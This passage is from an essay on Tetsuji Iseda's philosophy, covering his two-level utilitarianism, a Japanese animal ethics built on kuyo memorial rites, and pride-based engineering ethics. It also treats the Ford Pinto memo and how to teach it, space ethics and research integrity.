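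The result divides moral questions into two domains. In the settled domain, people follow the rules that most of their moral community already shares, including shared views about which rule comes first when two conflict. For example, killing an innocent person is far worse than lying, so nobody needs to calculate which to choose. In the unsettled domain, where existing rules can't answer the question, often because of a new technology, people should choose whatever produces the most welfare.

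Suppose surgeons can save patients with kidneys from genetically modified pigs, but the pigs must live in bare, sterile pens to prevent infection. Most people accept that we should treat the sick and that we shouldn't make animals suffer needlessly, but they don't agree on which comes first here. Someone applying Iseda's theory would weigh the years the patients gain against the pigs' distress, count both fairly, and check whether dialysis or better pens would produce a better total. The calculation might well favour the transplants, but it could never favour killing a person for their kidneys, because that question is already settled.

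Eating pork is a harder case for the theory. Most people think it is acceptable, so the question looks settled, even if a farmed pig suffers as much as one bred for its kidneys. Singer would condemn factory farming at once. A defender of Iseda could reply that factory farming conflicts with the shared rule against needless suffering, which would move it into the unsettled domain. Yahata says that the theory in general can be conservative or reformist, depending on where people draw the boundary. Iseda anticipated the complaint that utilitarianism would no longer be much use for social reform. In 2008 and 2009 he gave a talk and published a paper on whether animal liberation could become a new moral intuition, which would change the settled rules.

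The paper reappeared in *倫理学的に考える* (Thinking in Terms of Ethical Theory, 2012), a collection of ten essays. In its afterword Iseda says that philosophers dropped Hare because he seemed old-fashioned, rather than because they had refuted him. Iseda also tries in the collection to explain universalizability psychologically, through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes conflict. Nobutsugu Kanzaki, who later edited a book on space ethics with Iseda, reviewed the collection in 2014 and doubted that this explanation would interest anyone who didn't already follow Hare.

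Kanzaki mainly criticizes Iseda's approach to the unsettled domain, where Iseda recommends utilitarianism because it always gives some answer, while most other theories give no way to proceed. Kanzaki compares this to owning a compass that you admit is often wrong when you can check it against a map, then trusting it where there is no map because it always points somewhere. This seems to me the most serious problem for the theory. Iseda can reply that utilitarianism goes wrong mainly when it overrides firm rules, and that the simple rules keep some force even in unsettled cases. But that only explains why the theory would do less damage there, not why its answers would be right.

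### Why the argument persuades some people and not others

Many people can't find a mistake in the argument from marginal cases but still eat meat. In a 2011 paper, subtitled as an attempt at "ethical attributor contextualism", Iseda asked why animal rights are persuasive. Applied to ethics instead of knowledge, contextualism would make the standard for calling an act wrong depend on the context of the person judging it. "Eating meat is wrong" could then be true in a seminar, where people demand a reason for every distinction, but false at dinner, where nobody questions ordinary practice.

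This would explain why the argument can seem unanswerable one day and irrelevant the next. But it fits badly with Iseda's reply to the "realist". If the standards accepted at people's own dinner tables decided what was wrong, slave owners would have been right to ignore the abolitionists. A contextualist therefore needs to explain why people ought to move to the stricter context.

Iseda has the impression that Japanese audiences tend to be unmoved, even at lectures. One explanation is that the idea of absolute rights reached Japan only in modern times and still feels foreign. But human rights are also absolute rights, so Iseda warns that rejecting absolute rights altogether could undermine democracy. Another explanation is that many Japanese people may not expect moral judgements to be consistent. Dropping consistency would block the argument from marginal cases, but Iseda thinks it would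 also mean giving up one of the few tools people have for reasoning about moral questions.

Iseda has also looked for historical causes, in a 2008 talk in Sapporo and in studies of the animal protection movement of the Meiji period (1868–1912). Japan's first animal protection society was originally named for preventing cruelty to animals, but soon changed its name to refer to *dōbutsu aigo*, which adds the idea of love to that of protection. Iseda thinks the change reflects the Japanese movement's aim of cultivating loving feelings towards animals, whereas the Western societies mainly wanted people to treat them better. In his view, Japan's later welfare measures, including its rules on animal experiments, seem to have come mostly in response to pressure from abroad.

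### Gratitude to the dead

Iseda would like Japan to develop an animal ethics that its own people find convincing and that others can respect. He starts from *kuyō*, the memorial rites that many Japanese industries hold for the animals they kill. Nearly all institutions that experiment on animals hold these rites, including state universities, which normally avoid religious ceremonies. Even a Christian university, Nagoya Gakuin, has a service of thanks for its laboratory animals. People also hold rites for old needles and dolls. Iseda suggests that these objects, like the animals, were lost or discarded in the course of serving human beings.

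The rites can encourage better treatment of animals. At Akita University's ceremony in 2014, the speaker expressed gratitude and respect for the animals and promised to avoid needless animal use and reduce pain. The wish not to waste an animal's sacrifice also gives scientists a reason to complete and publish their work. Iseda rarely finds this idea in Western animal welfare.

But the rites can also make people feel better without changing anything. In a 1999 survey, 70% of researchers and students who worked on animal experiments said they felt guilt or reluctance, and 41% of those dealt with the feeling through *kuyō*. The scholar Ikuo Nakamura criticized the rites as a psychological and cultural device that lets individuals and businesses do as they please. Iseda accepts that the rites can have both effects.

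So Iseda describes the practice and criticizes part of it, but mainly wants to build a defensible ethics out of it. The 2016 paper sets five conditions that a minority culture's values should meet to stand beside those of the mainstream:

| Condition | How the ethics of memorial rites does, according to Iseda |
|---|---|
| It respects basic interests that don't depend on culture | Fails if a rite is supposed to excuse any use of animals |
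| It can be reconciled with other cultures' important interests | Same problem |
| It matters deeply to the culture | Passes, since the rites are so widespread |
| It isn't just convenient for the dominant group | Doubtful if the rites mainly relieve guilt |
| People have worked it out as a theory | Not yet |

Iseda asks whether it makes sense to thank a laboratory animal, since we normally thank those who help us willingly, and it would be odd for a robber to thank the victim. Iseda borrows an answer from a memorial service at the University of Guelph in Canada, which uses the word "gratefulness" for a similar feeling towards those we have had to sacrifice. Iseda therefore treats the ethics of *kuyō* as a relational ethics like the ethics of care, in which a parent's responsibility comes from the child's dependence. In *kuyō*, the responsibility comes from having benefited from an animal's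 sacrifice, whether or not the animal intended it. People who take this responsibility seriously would avoid unnecessary sacrifices, and so would arrive at something like the three Rs for their own reasons.

The obvious objection is that gratitude doesn't justify killing, just as a robber isn't excused by feeling grateful, spending the money wisely and resolving to rob fewer people. Iseda agrees that giving thanks can't make every use of animals acceptable. But the theory mostly covers how people should behave once they have decided that a sacrifice is necessary, and the people who decide are the ones who benefit. It also offers little guidance on animals with which people have no relationship. Iseda notes that care ethics has the same difficulty with strangers, and that its supporters have responded by extending care more widely or combining it with human rights. An ethics of *kuyō* would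 probably also need another theory, such as utilitarianism or animal rights, to determine when killing is permissible.

The same objection applies to *itadakimasu*, which Japanese people say before a meal. It literally means "I humbly receive", and many understand it as thanks to the animals and plants they are about to eat. At a symposium in February 2026, Iseda spoke on the origin of the "ethics of *itadakimasu*" and its connection with Japanese animal protection. In March 2025, Iseda also reviewed *The Buddhist and the Ethicist*, in which Singer and the Taiwanese Buddhist nun Shih Chao-Hwei discuss effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and time.

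Whaling is a difficult case for any ethics of gratitude. Iseda wrote about it in *Japanese Animal Ethics and Whaling* (2021), for a National Museum of Ethnology volume on whaling around the world. Japanese whaling villages have put up memorial stones for whales since the early Edo period, some four hundred years ago. Under the conditions in the 2016 paper, this is good evidence that the rites matter deeply to those communities. But many opponents of whaling abroad object to killing whales at all, so neither more sincere thanks nor a less painful harpoon would satisfy them.

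## What does Iseda say should make engineers act well?

Iseda's pride-based approach grounds engineers' ethics in their pride in doing their work well. He proposed it because he thought the usual reasons for engineers to behave ethically, which came from American textbooks, would not convince Japanese students. The approach is similar to the ethics of memorial rites, in which people treat animals better because of the gratitude they already feel.

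### Why engineering schools needed a textbook

Japanese universities and technical colleges began teaching engineering ethics in the late 1990s, and the subject soon spread because of new rules. The Japan Accreditation Board for Engineering Education (JABEE), founded in 1999, made an understanding of engineers' responsibility to society one of its criteria for accrediting courses. Under a revised law that took effect in 2001, licensed engineers had to try not to harm public safety or the environment, and graduates of accredited courses could skip the first of the two licensing exams. Engineering societies were writing or revising their codes of ethics at about the same time.

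Keita Sugihara (2007), in *なぜ社会契約モデルを重視する必要があるのか* (Why Is the Social-Contract Model Required in Engineering Ethics?), traces most of this to globalization. Countries were starting to recognize each other's engineering qualifications, and Japanese graduates risked being at a disadvantage if their training didn't match foreign standards. There were domestic reasons too. For example, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan wrote its code after the 1995 sodium leak at the Monju fast-breeder reactor.

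Courses therefore spread before teachers had agreed on what to teach. Iseda's Nagoya colleague Kazuhisa Todayama (2007) called the result "chaos" in *「技術者倫理教育」とは何か また何であるべきか* (What Is Engineering Ethics Education, and What Should It Be?). By 2012 Iseda thought the subject had settled down, as he wrote in a review of two newer books.

*誇り高い技術者になろう* (Let Us Be Engineers with Pride, 2004; second edition 2012) is a textbook for engineering students. Iseda edited it with Todayama and Kotaro Kuroda, a professor in Nagoya's Graduate School of Engineering. Teachers at Nagoya and Nanzan University based their course materials on it, according to KAKEN, the national database of research grants. Sugihara wrote the passage on the Ford Pinto, and credits the three editors jointly with the book's argument about why engineers have special responsibilities.

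### A contract with society

The usual explanation of those responsibilities is that engineering is a profession, like medicine or law. Sugihara takes the details from an American textbook by Charles Harris, Michael Pritchard and Michael Rabins, which gives a profession five features:

- entering it takes long intellectual training;
- people's well-being depends on its knowledge and skills;
- its members have a monopoly, or nearly one, on the service they provide;
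- they have a lot of freedom in how they work;
- they follow a code of ethics.

In the social-contract model, these features are parts of an unspoken bargain. Professionals serve the public and police themselves, and in return society gives them respect, good pay and independence. An engineer should follow the code because it sets out the engineers' side of the bargain.

In *How Should We Foster Professional Integrity of Engineers in Japan?* (2008), Iseda argues that this won't motivate Japanese students, because society hasn't kept its side of the bargain. Japanese engineers have no special privileges, high incomes or high status. Engineering as a profession, in the sense the model needs, didn't exist in Japan ten years earlier. For the same reason, Iseda rejects a second common explanation, that certain duties come with membership of the profession. A student who gains little from belonging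 to a profession has little reason to accept its conditions.

The textbook also criticizes the contract itself as a "dry" business relationship. It cites an engineer who acted ethically and said that the highest reward comes from within oneself, which doesn't fit the idea of a trade with society. The model doesn't explain why Japanese craftsmen have long been known for strict standards about their work either, since few people would call carpentry a profession in the sense above.

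Sugihara agrees that the contract doesn't yet describe Japanese engineers, but he defends it. He argues that the new law, the accreditation system and the codes were all attempts to make engineering a profession, so it would be odd to teach engineering ethics without the idea behind it. He adds that a teacher can use the contract model alongside other reasons for acting responsibly. This is a good case for keeping the model in the course, but a weaker reply to Iseda's point about motivation, because a student deciding how to behave now can't rely on respect and independence that society may grant later.

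### How pride is meant to work

Becoming an engineer takes training that not everyone can complete, so it is something to be proud of. But engineers who neglect their responsibilities can't honestly stay proud of themselves. According to the textbook, this gives them a reason to act responsibly regardless of what society offers in return.

Suppose an engineer is checking a bracket inside a lift shaft, where no inspector will look. The contract model gives her a reason to check it properly if she values her side of the bargain. Pride gives her a reason even if nobody thanks her or pays her more, because being able to feel proud of the work is itself a reward. Iseda says that philosophers who study the virtues had analysed pride without seeing its full potential. Professional pride is unusual because it can benefit the public directly, by motivating good work. He describes the evidence that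 this approach works as only suggestive.

Many engineering ethics courses consist largely of accidents, scandals and dilemmas, which can discourage students. In *技術者倫理教育に関する一考察* (A Reflection on Engineering Ethics Education, 2019), Kobayashi, a teacher at a technical college in Kumamoto, reports that after a class on an imaginary engineer's dilemma, a student told him he no longer felt confident about becoming an engineer if the job involved such hard choices. Iseda's 2005–2006 project on pride-based teaching found in the literature that directing students' attention to the positive side of engineering may help. Teachers could pair each accident with a case in which an engineer prevented one, and ask students what that engineer had reason to be proud of.

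### Pride in what?

An engineer can also be proud of the wrong thing. A car design team may take pride in meeting a tough price target and resist a safety change that would raise the price above it. Loyal employees may hide a defect to protect a company they are proud of, and members of a trade may unite against outside critics.

Iseda's proposal partly deals with this, because he wants to foster pride connected with the importance of engineers' services to society. Someone who hides a defect isn't serving society well and so has no right to that kind of pride. But this only tells teachers which pride to encourage, and after a course lasting a few months, an employer may spend decades encouraging pride in the company.

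The project's final report on KAKEN comes closest to a reply. In it, Iseda and his colleagues asked whether pride-based teaching leads to an undesirable elitism, and concluded that they couldn't answer without studying the psychology and sociology of how occupations become professions. Those studies would also help with the problem of company loyalty, since both issues depend on how engineers' pride develops once they start work.

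Engineers also need more than pride to decide what good work is. The contract model is more useful here, because a code can include an explicit rule that public safety comes first. In a 2013 talk to robotics researchers, Iseda presented pride and contract as two ways of understanding engineering ethics. The most promising way to combine them may be to rely mainly on pride for motivation and mainly on the codes for standards.

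Even then, an engineer who speaks up may be fired. Sugihara recounts how San Francisco's rapid transit system dismissed engineering staff in the early 1970s after they reported doubts about its trains. In 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers backed them in court, citing the duty in its own code to protect the public. Pride doesn't give engineers that kind of support. Iseda took up the problem in a 2014 paper on engineers' independence and autonomy, the Japanese words for which are both pronounced *jiritsu*. He uses the sociology of professions to examine what institutions conscientious engineers need to act ethically.

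### The Ford Pinto and its famous memo

The Ford Pinto case is the best-known case in engineering ethics, and it seems well suited to teaching students what not to do. Iseda (2016), in *フォード・ピント事件をどう教えるべきか* (How Should We Teach the Ford Pinto Case?), begins with the version many Japanese textbooks give. In this version, Ford launched the Pinto in 1970 as a small car that weighed less than 2,000 pounds and cost less than $2,000. Its fuel tank was just in front of the rear bumper, and some Pintos caught fire when other cars hit them from behind. In a memo that later came to light in court, Ford had compared the cost of an $11 safety improvement with the cost of the deaths and injuries it would prevent, and judged the improvement too expensive.

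The figures are real:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Improving cars | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Improving light trucks | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
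| **All costs** | | | **$137.5 million** |

The costs are almost three times the benefits. Harris and his co-authors misprinted the benefits as $49.15 million. Iseda found the same mistake in a popular Japanese textbook, whose authors had apparently copied the total without checking it.

But the table isn't about the Pinto's design. It comes from a report that two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, wrote in 1973, about three years after the car went on sale. Ford submitted the report to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to oppose a stricter rule on fuel leaks. The table covers leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Its vehicle counts are for the whole American industry, which is why they include light trucks. The $200,000 is the regulator's estimate of what a death costs society, not the compensation Ford expected to pay. The Pinto's designers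 apparently didn't see the report until years later.

Iseda traces the confusion largely to "Pinto Madness", a 1977 article by Mark Dowie in the magazine *Mother Jones*. A careful reader could learn from the article that Ford had sent the calculation to the government. But Dowie also called the calculation an internal memo and said Ford had not released it to the public, which made it sound secret. Dowie is the source of the claim that about 500 people burned to death in Pintos. A 1977 investigation by the regulator found 38 fires from rear-end collisions, with 27 deaths and 24 injuries. Iseda accepts that the regulator probably missed some, but thinks 500 is greatly exaggerated.

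None of this clears Ford. In the summer of 1969, engineers ran rear-impact tests on four cars modified to resemble the Pinto, and all four leaked fuel at only about 17 to 21 miles per hour. Tests after the launch gave similar results, while the Ford Capri, which had its tank above the axle, did much better. Ford's engineers found several ways to make the Pinto meet the proposed standard, including a rubber bag inside the tank for $5.08 and a plastic shield for $2.35. Ford rejected them. A 1971 memo had advised that waiting two years to make such changes would save $20.9 million. That memo is much closer to the classroom story than the famous table is.

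Harley Copp, a Ford safety engineer, had opposed the Pinto's launch and later left the company. He testified for Richard Grimshaw, who was 13 when he was severely burned in a Pinto in 1972. Copp said Ford did weigh lives and injuries against savings. As Iseda reads the appeal judgment, the court put the Grush–Saunby report aside but accepted Copp's testimony. Grimshaw won damages, but a court acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in a separate criminal case in 1980.

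When the Pinto went on sale, there was no American standard for fuel leaks in rear-end crashes, so Iseda warns that it may be anachronistic to condemn Ford as if every carmaker at the time obviously had to consider them. He shows the same caution towards early research on blood type. The warning applies less to what the company did after the tests, since by then Ford knew about the weakness and had affordable ways to fix it.

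### How to teach a story that isn't true

Iseda compares eight ways of using the case:

| Approach | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the usual story | Makes a strong impression | False, perhaps defamatory, and students may later find out |
| Teach it, then correct it | Keeps the impact and may encourage checking | Can confuse students |
| Use the report as indirect evidence of Ford's culture | Accurate, with some impact | Students can't easily relate to changing a company's culture |
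| Discuss the gap between Ford's and society's ideas of acceptable risk | Accurate | May make Ford's attitude seem fine |
| Discuss how governments regulate car safety | Accurate | Moves away from engineers and may justify the calculation |
| Teach the Pinto without the report | Avoids the error | Ford may look like an innocent victim |
| Drop the case | Avoids the error | Loses a potentially good example |
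| Turn it into fiction | Keeps the calculation without misleading anyone | Students may not take it seriously |

The first edition of Iseda's textbook taught the Pinto case without the calculation, and the second edition dropped the case. In 2016 Iseda suggested that teachers could use a fictional story like that of the 1991 film *Class Action*, which is loosely based on the Pinto case, and include a memo like the famous one. Students would discuss the story first and could then learn what happened at Ford. Teachers already use another fictional case, "Gilbane Gold", successfully.

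Iseda accepts that students can learn from an invented example, since an ethics class isn't a history class. He objects to the false version because a teacher who presents an invented example as fact may also be teaching that it is fine to lie for a good purpose. The fictional version avoids this problem with little loss.

It doesn't settle what students should learn from the calculation, though. Iseda points out that if nobody compared the cost of safety with the lives it saves, we would have to keep reducing risk without limit and end up giving up cars. Regulators have to make such comparisons, but engineers could work within the regulators' standards, value life as highly as possible and not casually weigh it against cost. Iseda thinks a utilitarian can support this division because people with these habits tend to produce better results. This division resembles the two-level theory he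 takes from Hare.

The Pinto does not fit that division well. Its designers had no rear-impact standard to follow, and Ford was lobbying the regulator that was writing one. Engineers in that position have to make some of the comparison themselves, or at least tell the regulator honestly what their tests show. A fictional memo that only makes students angry at the arithmetic would prepare them poorly for this. Teachers would do better to ask them which costs and deaths the memo left out, who should decide, and what they would do if the company hid the test results.

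### Space, weapons and research

Iseda has also applied engineering ethics to newer technologies. In December 2022 he lectured to the Kansai branch of the Engineering Academy of Japan on AI and automation from the perspective of the history and philosophy of engineering ethics. He supervised the January 2026 volume *AI時代の哲学* (Philosophy in the Age of AI) but did not write it.

His work on space is more extensive. He edited *宇宙倫理学* (Space Ethics, 2018) with Nobutsugu Kanzaki and Makoto Kureha, and a 2022 book with Kureha that invites readers to discuss space development. His talks and articles cover the use of space resources, encounters with alien life and exposure to radiation. Astronauts receive much more radiation than most workers on Earth are allowed to. Someone who accepts this has to explain whether the astronauts' consent, the value of the mission or something else justifies it, and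 whether the same reason would justify higher doses for nuclear plant workers.

As a member of UNESCO's COMEST, Iseda has helped explain its report on the ethics of exploring and using outer space. He spoke about the report's implications at an international workshop in Kyoto in November 2025 and gave an overview of it at a space symposium in February 2026.

Iseda and Hirotsugu Ohba gave a talk in 2019 on why just war theory is difficult to apply in space. The theory sets conditions for when a country may go to war and how it may fight, including a ban on attacking civilians. A satellite can guide missiles and civilian ships at the same time, and debris from destroying it can damage other countries' satellites for years, so an attack on a satellite is hard to keep within the theory's limits.

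The same mixture of uses makes military research hard to judge. Iseda examined utilitarian arguments about war in a 2006 paper and published a chapter on utilitarianism and military research in 2022. In a July 2025 talk, he moved from just war to "just military research and just dual use", where dual use refers to research with both civilian and military applications. In April 2026, he discussed dual use and the image of the ethical researcher at a research integrity seminar for Nagoya's science faculty.

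Research integrity raises the problem of motivation again. *Research Culture and Integrity in Japan* (Ito, Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2026), a qualitative study that Iseda co-authored, describes how misconduct and misuse of funds have damaged Japanese research. In 2006 the Science Council of Japan issued a code of conduct, revised in 2013, and the education ministry issued guidelines, revised in 2014. Such rules set out what researchers must not do, but not what researchers themselves think integrity requires. The same team had explored researchers' views in a pilot study with focus groups, which it presented in 2023.

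In May 2026, Iseda spoke at the World Conference on Research Integrity about using Confucian virtues as a coherent scheme for teaching research ethics, Kyoto University reports. These virtues may be more familiar to students in East Asia than the language of professional codes. But they traditionally include loyalty and respect for seniors, which could discourage a junior researcher from speaking up about a suspicion that the head of the laboratory is inventing data. Teachers would have to make clear, as with engineers' pride, that loyalty to the people one works for doesn't come before the public.
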